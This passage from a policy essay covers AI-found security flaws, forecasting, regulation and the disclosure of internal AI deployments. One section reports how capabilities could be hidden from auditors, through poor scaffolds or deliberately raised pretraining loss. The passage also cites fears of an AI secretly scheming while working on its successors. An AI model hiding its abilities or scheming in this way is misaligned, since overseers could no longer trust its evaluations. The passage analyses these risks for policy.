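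WannaCry suggests that installing patches could take up much of that time. Attackers can also move quickly once they know of a flaw. In RAND's data, human developers took a median of 22 days to go from finding a flaw to having a working exploit. Early access will therefore help least where organisations rarely update their computers, and smaller software projects may get no early access.

AI may also raise the rediscovery rate for software flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private and public researchers might find different flaws because they used different techniques. If attackers and defenders both ask similar models to search the same program, they will probably find more of the same flaws. Each zero-day a government holds would then have a shorter life and be more likely to be known to someone else already. Herr concluded from the 2017 data, as quoted in CyberScoop, that a high rediscovery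 rate means agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more strictly. That argument becomes stronger if AI raises the rate, although the 2017 studies can't show how large the increase would be.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find two new attacks on cryptography and described both publicly. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing they could exploit immediately.

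Publication also let outsiders check the claims. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, which took a few hours. The AES result was harder to check because, although a computer can verify a formal proof, experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

The companies were much more secretive about their next findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They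 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two American notices from 2 December. In one, which only the NSA signed, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. In the other, three federal bodies including the NSA said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. They may have referred to different periods, since a weakness can be harmless this week and serious in a few years, but readers didn't have the details to check.

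Coordinated disclosure is much harder here than for an ordinary flaw. Microsoft could fix Windows, but there is no single company to notify that could fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Every organisation that relies on a weak algorithm must replace it, in this case with newer standards that the findings don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organisations could take years.

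That delay matters because the chance that someone else finds the same weaknesses grows with time. At a rate of 50% a year, the collision formula gives a chance of about 33% within seven months and 88% within three years. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed has the information to estimate the real rate. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the rate could be high, but their statement leaves open whether they found the same ones. The companies also withheld the dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long either had kept its findings secret.

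Even this limited disclosure may help attackers. Rival research groups now know that AI can find serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which gives them more reason to look for them. The companies evidently judged the warning worth this risk. They noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

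Telling the US government first also raises the question the VEP was meant to answer. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it could urge everyone to change algorithms while using the weaknesses against those who haven't switched yet. There is no public evidence that it is doing this, and its call for a faster change would eventually make the weaknesses useless. But outsiders can't check how the government balances the two interests.

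Withholding the methods could prevent a jump in attackers' capabilities if organisations replace the weak algorithms before anyone else finds the weaknesses. The details would then be largely harmless once public, as those of differential cryptanalysis were for DES. If another group finds the weaknesses first, organisations still using the old algorithms could suddenly lose their protection, and the companies' secrecy would only have delayed the danger.

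## Whether seeing progress leads society to prepare

A warning about weak cryptography protects people only if they replace the weak algorithms in time. Advances in AI are similar. Premise 5, that small visible steps leave society better prepared than a jump does, depends on a chain of events: information about progress becomes public, people notice it, believe it, act on it, and finish preparing before the danger arrives. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the chances of these events, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then the chance that society is prepared is

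$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

Openness mainly raises $p_1$. If it raises $p_1$ from 20% to 100% and each of the other chances is 80%, society's chance of being prepared rises from 8% to 41%. If people instead act on their beliefs only 10% of the time, it rises from 1% to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that publishing more helps little if people or governments don't respond.

### Noticing and believing

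In August 2021 a research group at Berkeley set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of mathematics competition problems. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025. Steinhardt also paid a second group, which had a good record on AI, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

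These forecasters had little clear public evidence to go on. Only a few early results were available, and Google published the record-breaking one on the day the forecasts were due. The following year's predictions were better. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH score of 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did overall. But the contest's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. One participant skipped that question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so secrecy had kept the best evidence from the other forecasters.

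A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. Both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about all technology.

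Forecasts made later, with much more public data, were often too low as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The median expert surveyed in 2025 for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI announced its model's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. The faster trend that began in 2024 was public, but people disagreed about what it meant, and Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't know whether it would last.

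People who followed AI closely made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* surveyed 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research, but 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. A few people expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

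Public data were therefore good enough for attentive people to make useful forecasts. But governments have to decide which forecasters to believe before the results are in, and a good record is only limited help in choosing. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate near-term forecasters did not consistently hold any particular view of the long-term risks.

Most people do not follow benchmarks. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it published large gains on some of the hardest tests available, but the news hardly reached the public. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, points out that many mainstream news sites did not mention the model in the following weeks, while headlines elsewhere suggested that AI was slowing down. Few people do graduate-level science, so few could see the improvement for themselves.

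Beliefs about AI catch up with its progress after a delay. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. If the best forecasters need most of a year to adjust, the public and its representatives may need longer.

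### Wide concern and little legislation

By late 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Members of Congress proposed many AI bills. A draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of them would have required developers to report incidents and undergo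 outside audits. Senators were negotiating a stronger bill, a draft of which would have let the federal government block unsafe models and given AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

That bill made little progress either. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. On 16 September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the chance to act before November's elections "essentially shut". Two weeks later, their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, so a lack of visible progress does not explain why Congress failed to act.

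One explanation is that many people are concerned about AI but few consider it a top priority. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Someone can tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and still vote based on prices or immigration. Politicians also disagreed about who should make the rules, because several drafts would have taken power from the states.

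Outside Congress, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models in 2025, and the European Union has a broad AI law. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, though most such efforts were voluntary. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" that makes some delay reasonable. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

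### Three threats that people saw coming

The year 2000 computer problem was an earlier threat that people saw coming. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Specialists pointed this out decades in advance, but most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. By then, organisations knew the deadline, each was responsible for the systems it ran, and programmers knew how to correct the dates. President Clinton appointed a national coordinator in 1998, and Congress limited the legal risk for companies that shared information about their readiness. Organisations spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and few serious failures followed.

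Some of that spending was probably unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few serious problems, though they could use fixes that software suppliers had already written for customers elsewhere. When preparation succeeds, it is often hard to tell how much of it was needed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Experts had also long warned of a pandemic like Covid-19, but nobody knew when it would come or which virus would cause it. Related coronaviruses had caused outbreaks in 2003 and 2012, and governments had run exercises. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by preparedness and put the United States first and Britain second. Both then lost far more people, relative to population, than New Zealand, which ranked 35th. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries and territories found that such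 scores did not predict infection rates, whereas trust in government and in other people did. Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that the index predicted deaths better after they adjusted for age and unreported deaths, so the scores had some predictive value. But it is easier to count laboratories and written plans than to predict whether leaders will use them or people will cooperate.

The Covid vaccines were the main exception. Researchers produced them within a year, partly because they had already learned from related coronaviruses how to stabilise the protein the vaccines target. They had a specific technical problem and knew it was their job to solve it.

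The move to quantum-resistant cryptography has been slower. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the main forms of public-key cryptography. The American standards agency, NIST, began a competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. The US government aimed to move most of its systems by 2035. The change was far from complete in late 2026, even before AI uncovered new weaknesses in existing cryptography.

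Nobody knows when a powerful enough quantum computer will exist, so the work is easy to postpone. NIST can choose algorithms, but each organisation has to replace its own. For most of the period there was also no trustworthy replacement. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anyone who had adopted SIKE early would have had to switch again, so the evidence dilemma applied here too.

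| Threat | Known date | Clear owner | Known fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 bug | Yes | Whoever ran each system | Yes | Largely fixed in time |
| Covid-19 | No | Split between many agencies and governments | In part | Uneven response, fast vaccines |
| Quantum attacks on cryptography | No | NIST for the standards, every organisation for the switch | Since 2024 | Still incomplete after 32 years |

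These three cases suggest, but don't prove, that having a deadline, someone responsible and a known fix matters more than how early the warning comes. The year-2000 repairs succeeded after only a few years of serious work, while three decades of warning were not enough to prepare cryptography.

Most dangers from advanced AI have no fixed date and only partial fixes, and people don't agree on who is responsible for dealing with them. Visible progress helps most with timing, because a public trend lets people estimate when a capability will arrive. Without a date, a government or company can still prepare by deciding in advance what it will do if a model passes a particular test. Seeing progress does much less to settle who is responsible, but it can help researchers find fixes by showing them what they need to defend against.

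### Adaptation buffers

Society can prepare for a dangerous capability after it first appears in one company's laboratory and before it becomes widely available. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences. They could help power companies secure their networks, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread.

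The buffer exists because new capabilities start out expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computing and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more people can reach it. For example, the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, so the largest spenders stay ahead and usually meet new dangers first.

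Suppose that using a capability costs $K$ at first, that the cost falls by a factor of $h$ each year, and that it becomes dangerous once it costs no more than $A$. If outsiders learn of the capability $L$ years after it first exists, the time they have to prepare is

$$T = \frac{\ln(K/A)}{\ln h} - L$$

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $1 after about 2.7 years. If the developer keeps the capability secret for the first six months, the public will have about 2.2 years' notice before the cost reaches $1. At the ImageNet example's slower rate of about 3.8-fold a year, the same fall would take 5.2 years.

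Although secrecy about capabilities uses up part of the buffer, secrecy about methods can lengthen it, because outsiders' costs fall more slowly. Suppose a capability first needs a $100 million training run and becomes dangerous when the run costs $100,000. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years. If everyone's methods also improve sixfold a year, the cost falls that far in about 3.2 years. If outsiders have only public methods, and those improve twofold a year, it takes about 6.6 years. Publishing methods would therefore give society less time, which counts against premise 5 as far as methods are concerned.

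People don't have to wait for training to become cheap if another developer releases a downloadable model with the same capability. The best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. If a developer hides a capability for three months and a downloadable model matches it eight months after it first existed, defenders have only five months to prepare after they learn of it.

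Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability for a while, and by forecasting it more clearly so that work can begin before it exists. She opposes trying to block access forever, since the authorities would have to watch more and more people as the cost fell. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or the defences are hard to build. There may be no buffer if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. An elicitation overhang is especially dangerous because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

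Giving defenders early access to the strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may work less well outside cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers, because even an excellent model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

### Longer warning or later arrival

Openness may bring a danger closer as well as making it easier to see, because demonstrations can speed up competitors. What society gains in warning it may partly lose in time for safety research. The time to prepare is

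$$\text{preparation time} = \text{arrival} - \text{awareness}$$

Suppose that a dangerous capability would arrive in 24 months under secrecy but in 18 months under openness.

| Months from now | Secrecy | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Society learns what is coming | 21 | 0 |
| The capability arrives | 24 | 18 |
| Time for society to prepare | 3 | 18 |
| Time for safety research | 24 | 18 |

Openness gives society 15 more months to prepare but gives safety researchers 6 fewer months to work. If a month of preparation is worth $w$ and a month of safety research is worth $r$, openness is better when $15w > 6r$, that is, when a month of research is worth less than 2.5 months of preparation.

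That comparison assumes that society starts work as soon as it can. Suppose instead that people take 11 months to notice the progress, believe it and begin to act. Openness then leaves 7 useful months and secrecy leaves none, so openness adds 7 months of preparation but takes away 6 months of research, which is close to an even trade. If the response takes 18 months or more, openness gives society no useful time and only makes the danger arrive sooner. The speed at which institutions respond therefore matters at least as much as the length of the warning.

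Eighteen months is too short to replace cryptography everywhere, but each system an organisation updates is safer, so partial work still helps. Partial preparation may help far less against some other dangers, such as a pandemic without a vaccine.

The example may be unfair to openness in two ways. First, the capability would arrive in 18 months instead of 24 only if demonstrations made progress a third faster. If the leading companies are already racing about as hard as they can, the actual speedup will be smaller. With progress only 10% faster, the capability would arrive after 21.8 months, and safety researchers would lose about two months instead of six. Second, under secrecy, mostly the company's own staff could use the 24 months for safety research, because outsiders can't study a system they don't know about.

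### Shocks, habituation and the response to ChatGPT

Some people doubt that gradual progress prepares society. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, people may get used to AI and never feel alarmed enough to act. Lovely writes that many supporters and opponents of regulation think the US government won't impose safeguards without a "warning shot" (a major incident or a frightening demonstration). On this view, a visible jump might prepare society better than a series of small steps, if the jump does little harm.

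ChatGPT is the best recent test, because it surprised people without any great jump in the underlying technology. In December 2022, shortly after its release, 38% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52%. In 2025 it was 50%, although AI had become far more capable. Concern stayed about the same over those two years of steady progress, whereas under a strong version of the habituation argument it should have fallen.

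Governments moved quickly by their usual standards. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. On 30 October, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. GPT-4 and public letters from AI researchers also came out during those 11 months, so ChatGPT was not the only cause.

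Much of the American response did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it took effect. Vice President Vance gave a speech in Paris the following month, only weeks after DeepSeek's R1 had shocked American investors and politicians. *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that the speech undercut momentum towards a common international approach. A government may respond to a shock by racing harder instead of making AI safer.

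Hidden algorithmic progress can also make a rule obsolete. The reporting requirement in Biden's executive order applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The requirement would not have covered these models even if the order had survived, because it relied on training compute, which better methods were making a less informative measure of capability.

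Governments in a hurry may also build the wrong institutions. Lawfare warns that reviewing AI models through an arbitrary process, with unclear rules and disputed legal authority, is unlikely to make them reliably safer. It adds that reviews focused on public releases could overlook models that companies use only internally, where some of the most serious risks may arise.

The European Union fared better because it already had a plan. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT's release made the work more urgent. They added rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and agreed on the text in December 2023, and those rules took effect in August 2025. Gradual, visible progress may be most useful for giving a few officials and researchers time to write plans that others will adopt only when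 they are frightened.

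## Disclosing capabilities without disclosing methods

If Bostrom is right that social planning needs openness about capabilities but not about methods, a company could warn society early without revealing its methods to rivals.

The warning would come while only the company's staff can use a model. Delaney and Acharya (2025) note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. They suggest treating those months as an adaptation buffer, but other organisations can use the time to prepare only if they know the capability exists. If a company reports a capability immediately, the disclosure lag is close to zero even when the release is months away.

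### What a company could disclose

| Disclosure | What outsiders would learn | What rivals would learn | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results of unreleased models | What the best internal model can do | Which abilities are within reach | Pick flattering tests, or spend far more computing per question than usual |
| Pretraining loss | How fast one stage of training is improving | Roughly how far ahead the company is | Change the test text or the way the model splits it |
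| Share of research done by AI | Whether AI is speeding up its own development | How much to invest in their own research agents | Count lines of code instead of useful results |
| Allocation of compute | How much effort goes into stronger models | A change of strategy, such as a large new training run | Label capability research as safety research |
| Date of first internal use | The length of the disclosure lag | The likely release schedule | Call early use a "test", or keep updating an old model |

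Benchmark results give the most direct warning of a jump in capabilities, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing what it cost to achieve, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A company can also make a model look weaker than it is by testing it with a poor scaffold.

Whether a company wants its figures to look better or worse depends on how others will use them. A low pretraining loss impresses investors. But Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor AI better, and a company under such a limit would want its loss to look high. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme way to do this, using a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any fragment containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite.

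An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler version. Suppose that a company trains its model to give one fragment in every thousand a probability of one in a billion instead of one half. The loss rises by

$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.02$$

This would hide most of a year's improvement at OpenAI's pace before February 2026, but only about seven weeks' worth at its pace since then. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately obscured.

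The share of research done by AI doesn't measure how much faster research goes. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, so by that measure agents did about 76% of the work. That doesn't mean research went four times as fast, because the agents may have done the less important tasks and experiments still need chips. At Anthropic, engineers' code output rose far more than the pace of model improvement did.

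A company would lose little by publishing the date it first used each model internally. Outsiders could subtract that date from the release date to get the disclosure lag, which they now have to infer from interviews and leaks. However, a model that engineers update every day has no obvious first day of use, so a disclosure rule would have to define one.

### Three proposals for models inside companies

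In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned that companies might reserve their best systems for automating their own research. They feared that an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals could work undetected on its successors, or that a company could gain great power before anyone outside noticed.

They recommended that companies test systems for such scheming before staff use them, limit who may use them and for what, set up two internal bodies to oversee their use, and draw up emergency plans with governments. Their remaining recommendation was "targeted transparency", under which a company would describe a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it, in a document for staff with clearance and relevant government agencies. In return, a government might offer help with energy or security. The public would not see the document,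 so the proposal would reduce officials' surprise more than anyone else's.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a short public report with a more detailed confidential one behind it. They cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Their list of questions falls under capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For companies that won't answer them all, they give priority to four:

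- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about differences in ability is the most relevant to sudden jumps. The answer to the question about human review would also give outsiders a rough idea of how much of its research a company has automated.

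Companies would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, or every 90 days, whichever came first. The 90-day rule alone would be too slow. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts 39 days after the model's training began. If reports came only every 90 days, there would be a 57% chance that none fell within those 39 days. Timely reporting would therefore depend largely on what counts as a significant change, which Charnock and colleagues leave to future work.

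In the newest proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want each company to log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers, and leaves 7% idle. They count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety, because a narrower definition would be easy to exploit. They admit that many cases are still hard to classify.

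Larsen and Dean designed these disclosures mainly to support a slowdown. They estimate very roughly that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. The percentages have two weaknesses as a warning of jumps. First, outsiders also need to know the company's total compute, because a company that cut the capability share from 64% to 19% while tripling its total would still use 89% as much compute for capability research as before. Second, the percentages don't show how efficiently the company uses its compute. Anthropic attributes most of its recent progress to better algorithms, which would largely not show up in a compute log.

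### What the law requires in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

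A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new model. Stix and colleagues had reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could often cover internal use. SB 53 excludes internal use by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. For models that only staff use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment it has made, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A California State Assembly analysis lists two late changes that weakened the bill. Lawmakers removed risk assessments for internally used models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

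The compute threshold may matter more than either change. It is the same as in Biden's revoked order, so if Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, SB 53 also doesn't cover most of the company's 2026 models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Its revised text, set out in the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), has the same compute threshold, definition of deployment and three-monthly summaries as California's SB 53. New York is stricter in some ways. Developers need the state's agreement to use a different reporting schedule, and they must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer also may not develop a frontier model in the state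 without filing a disclosure statement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law also starts in 2027.

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can follow them by signing a code of practice. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that requires a company's report on a model to describe how it has used the model, including in developing other models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which examined the rules in January 2026, found that companies must provide detailed capability assessments only when they release a model. For a model kept internal, a general description of company policy is enough. The AI Act exempts research before a product reaches the market but counts a company's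 "own use" as putting a system into service, so its coverage of internal models is unclear.

Congress has passed no comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would let federal regulators request code, training data and weights, but take action only against developers that release a system. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes another House bill, H.R. 9925, that could become the first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models.

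California may be the first to go further. In November 2026, Governor Newsom recommended independent testing throughout training and development, along with more transparency about automated AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such testing would cover models before release. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

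### The public, governments or evaluators

Current laws send most information about unreleased models only to governments. Governments can receive details that would help rivals or attackers if published, and can act on them. But premise 5 is about society's readiness, and much of the preparation falls to others. For example, every organisation has to replace its own weak cryptography, and it won't know to start if the only warning is in a confidential summary sent to a state office.

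The information may not be shared widely even within government. SB 53 restricts the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Its clause on passing reports to other agencies mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not these summaries. New York's text lets officials share them. The agency also needs people who can judge what it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

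Published figures reach everyone who might prepare, including the forecasters whose predictions improved as public data accumulated. But readers can't check the figures, and a company might word them vaguely, as Anthropic did when it told the public that AI had sped up its research by "less than" a factor of two.

Independent evaluators can check what a company claims, and more companies are giving them access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026. But evaluators often need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment made the warning harder to check, but the public still learned METR's main conclusion.

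For premise 5, the most useful arrangement would therefore be to publish a few numbers that an evaluator has verified and give dangerous details only to governments. A company would be allowed to remove supporting evidence from the evaluator's public report, but not the conclusion. SB 53 already has a suitable rule for documents that companies publish themselves. A developer that removes something must describe what kind of information it was, give a reason, and keep the full version for five years. Lawmakers could extend that rule to evaluators' reports.

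### Racing, comparability and marketing

Critics of disclosure worry that it will make companies race harder. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company might speed up its own automated research after seeing a rival move compute to such research, so they would give sensitive allocation figures only to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality. Larsen and Dean reach nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a company gains little by slowing down if its rivals don't believe it has, and that audited public figures would give them a reason to believe it. Both could be right, since disclosure can reassure rivals when a company is slowing down and alarm them when it is speeding up.

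Another objection is that figures from different companies aren't comparable. Part of the problem for pretraining loss is that models split text into fragments of different lengths, and companies can easily fix this by reporting loss per character. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 fragments with an average loss of 2.0, for a total of 500. The other uses 200 longer fragments with an average loss of 2.4, for a total of 480. The second model has a higher loss per fragment but predicts the text better, with a loss of 0.48 per character instead of 0.50. Companies would also have to use the same test text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. Even without a shared text, outsiders could compare a company's new figures with its earlier ones, which is enough to detect a change of pace.

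Capability results can also reveal methods, as when OpenAI showed that o1's results improved with more training and more time to think. A company could publish only the final score, without the curve showing how it rose, or wait a few months before publishing. Either would make the warning less useful, because outsiders need to know early how the score depends on spending. For most abilities, publishing the full results early seems to reveal little extra, since rivals learn much the same from the product when it goes on sale.

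The objection about marketing is harder to answer. Companies trying to raise money will publish their successes and leave out their failures. Regulators could reduce this by fixing the tests in advance and requiring results for every major internal model, including the number of attempts and the cost of each, but companies might respond by testing less. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish can discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, because they would have to disclose whatever they found. SB 53 does little to prevent either problem. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that usually wouldn't cover a flattering mathematics score.
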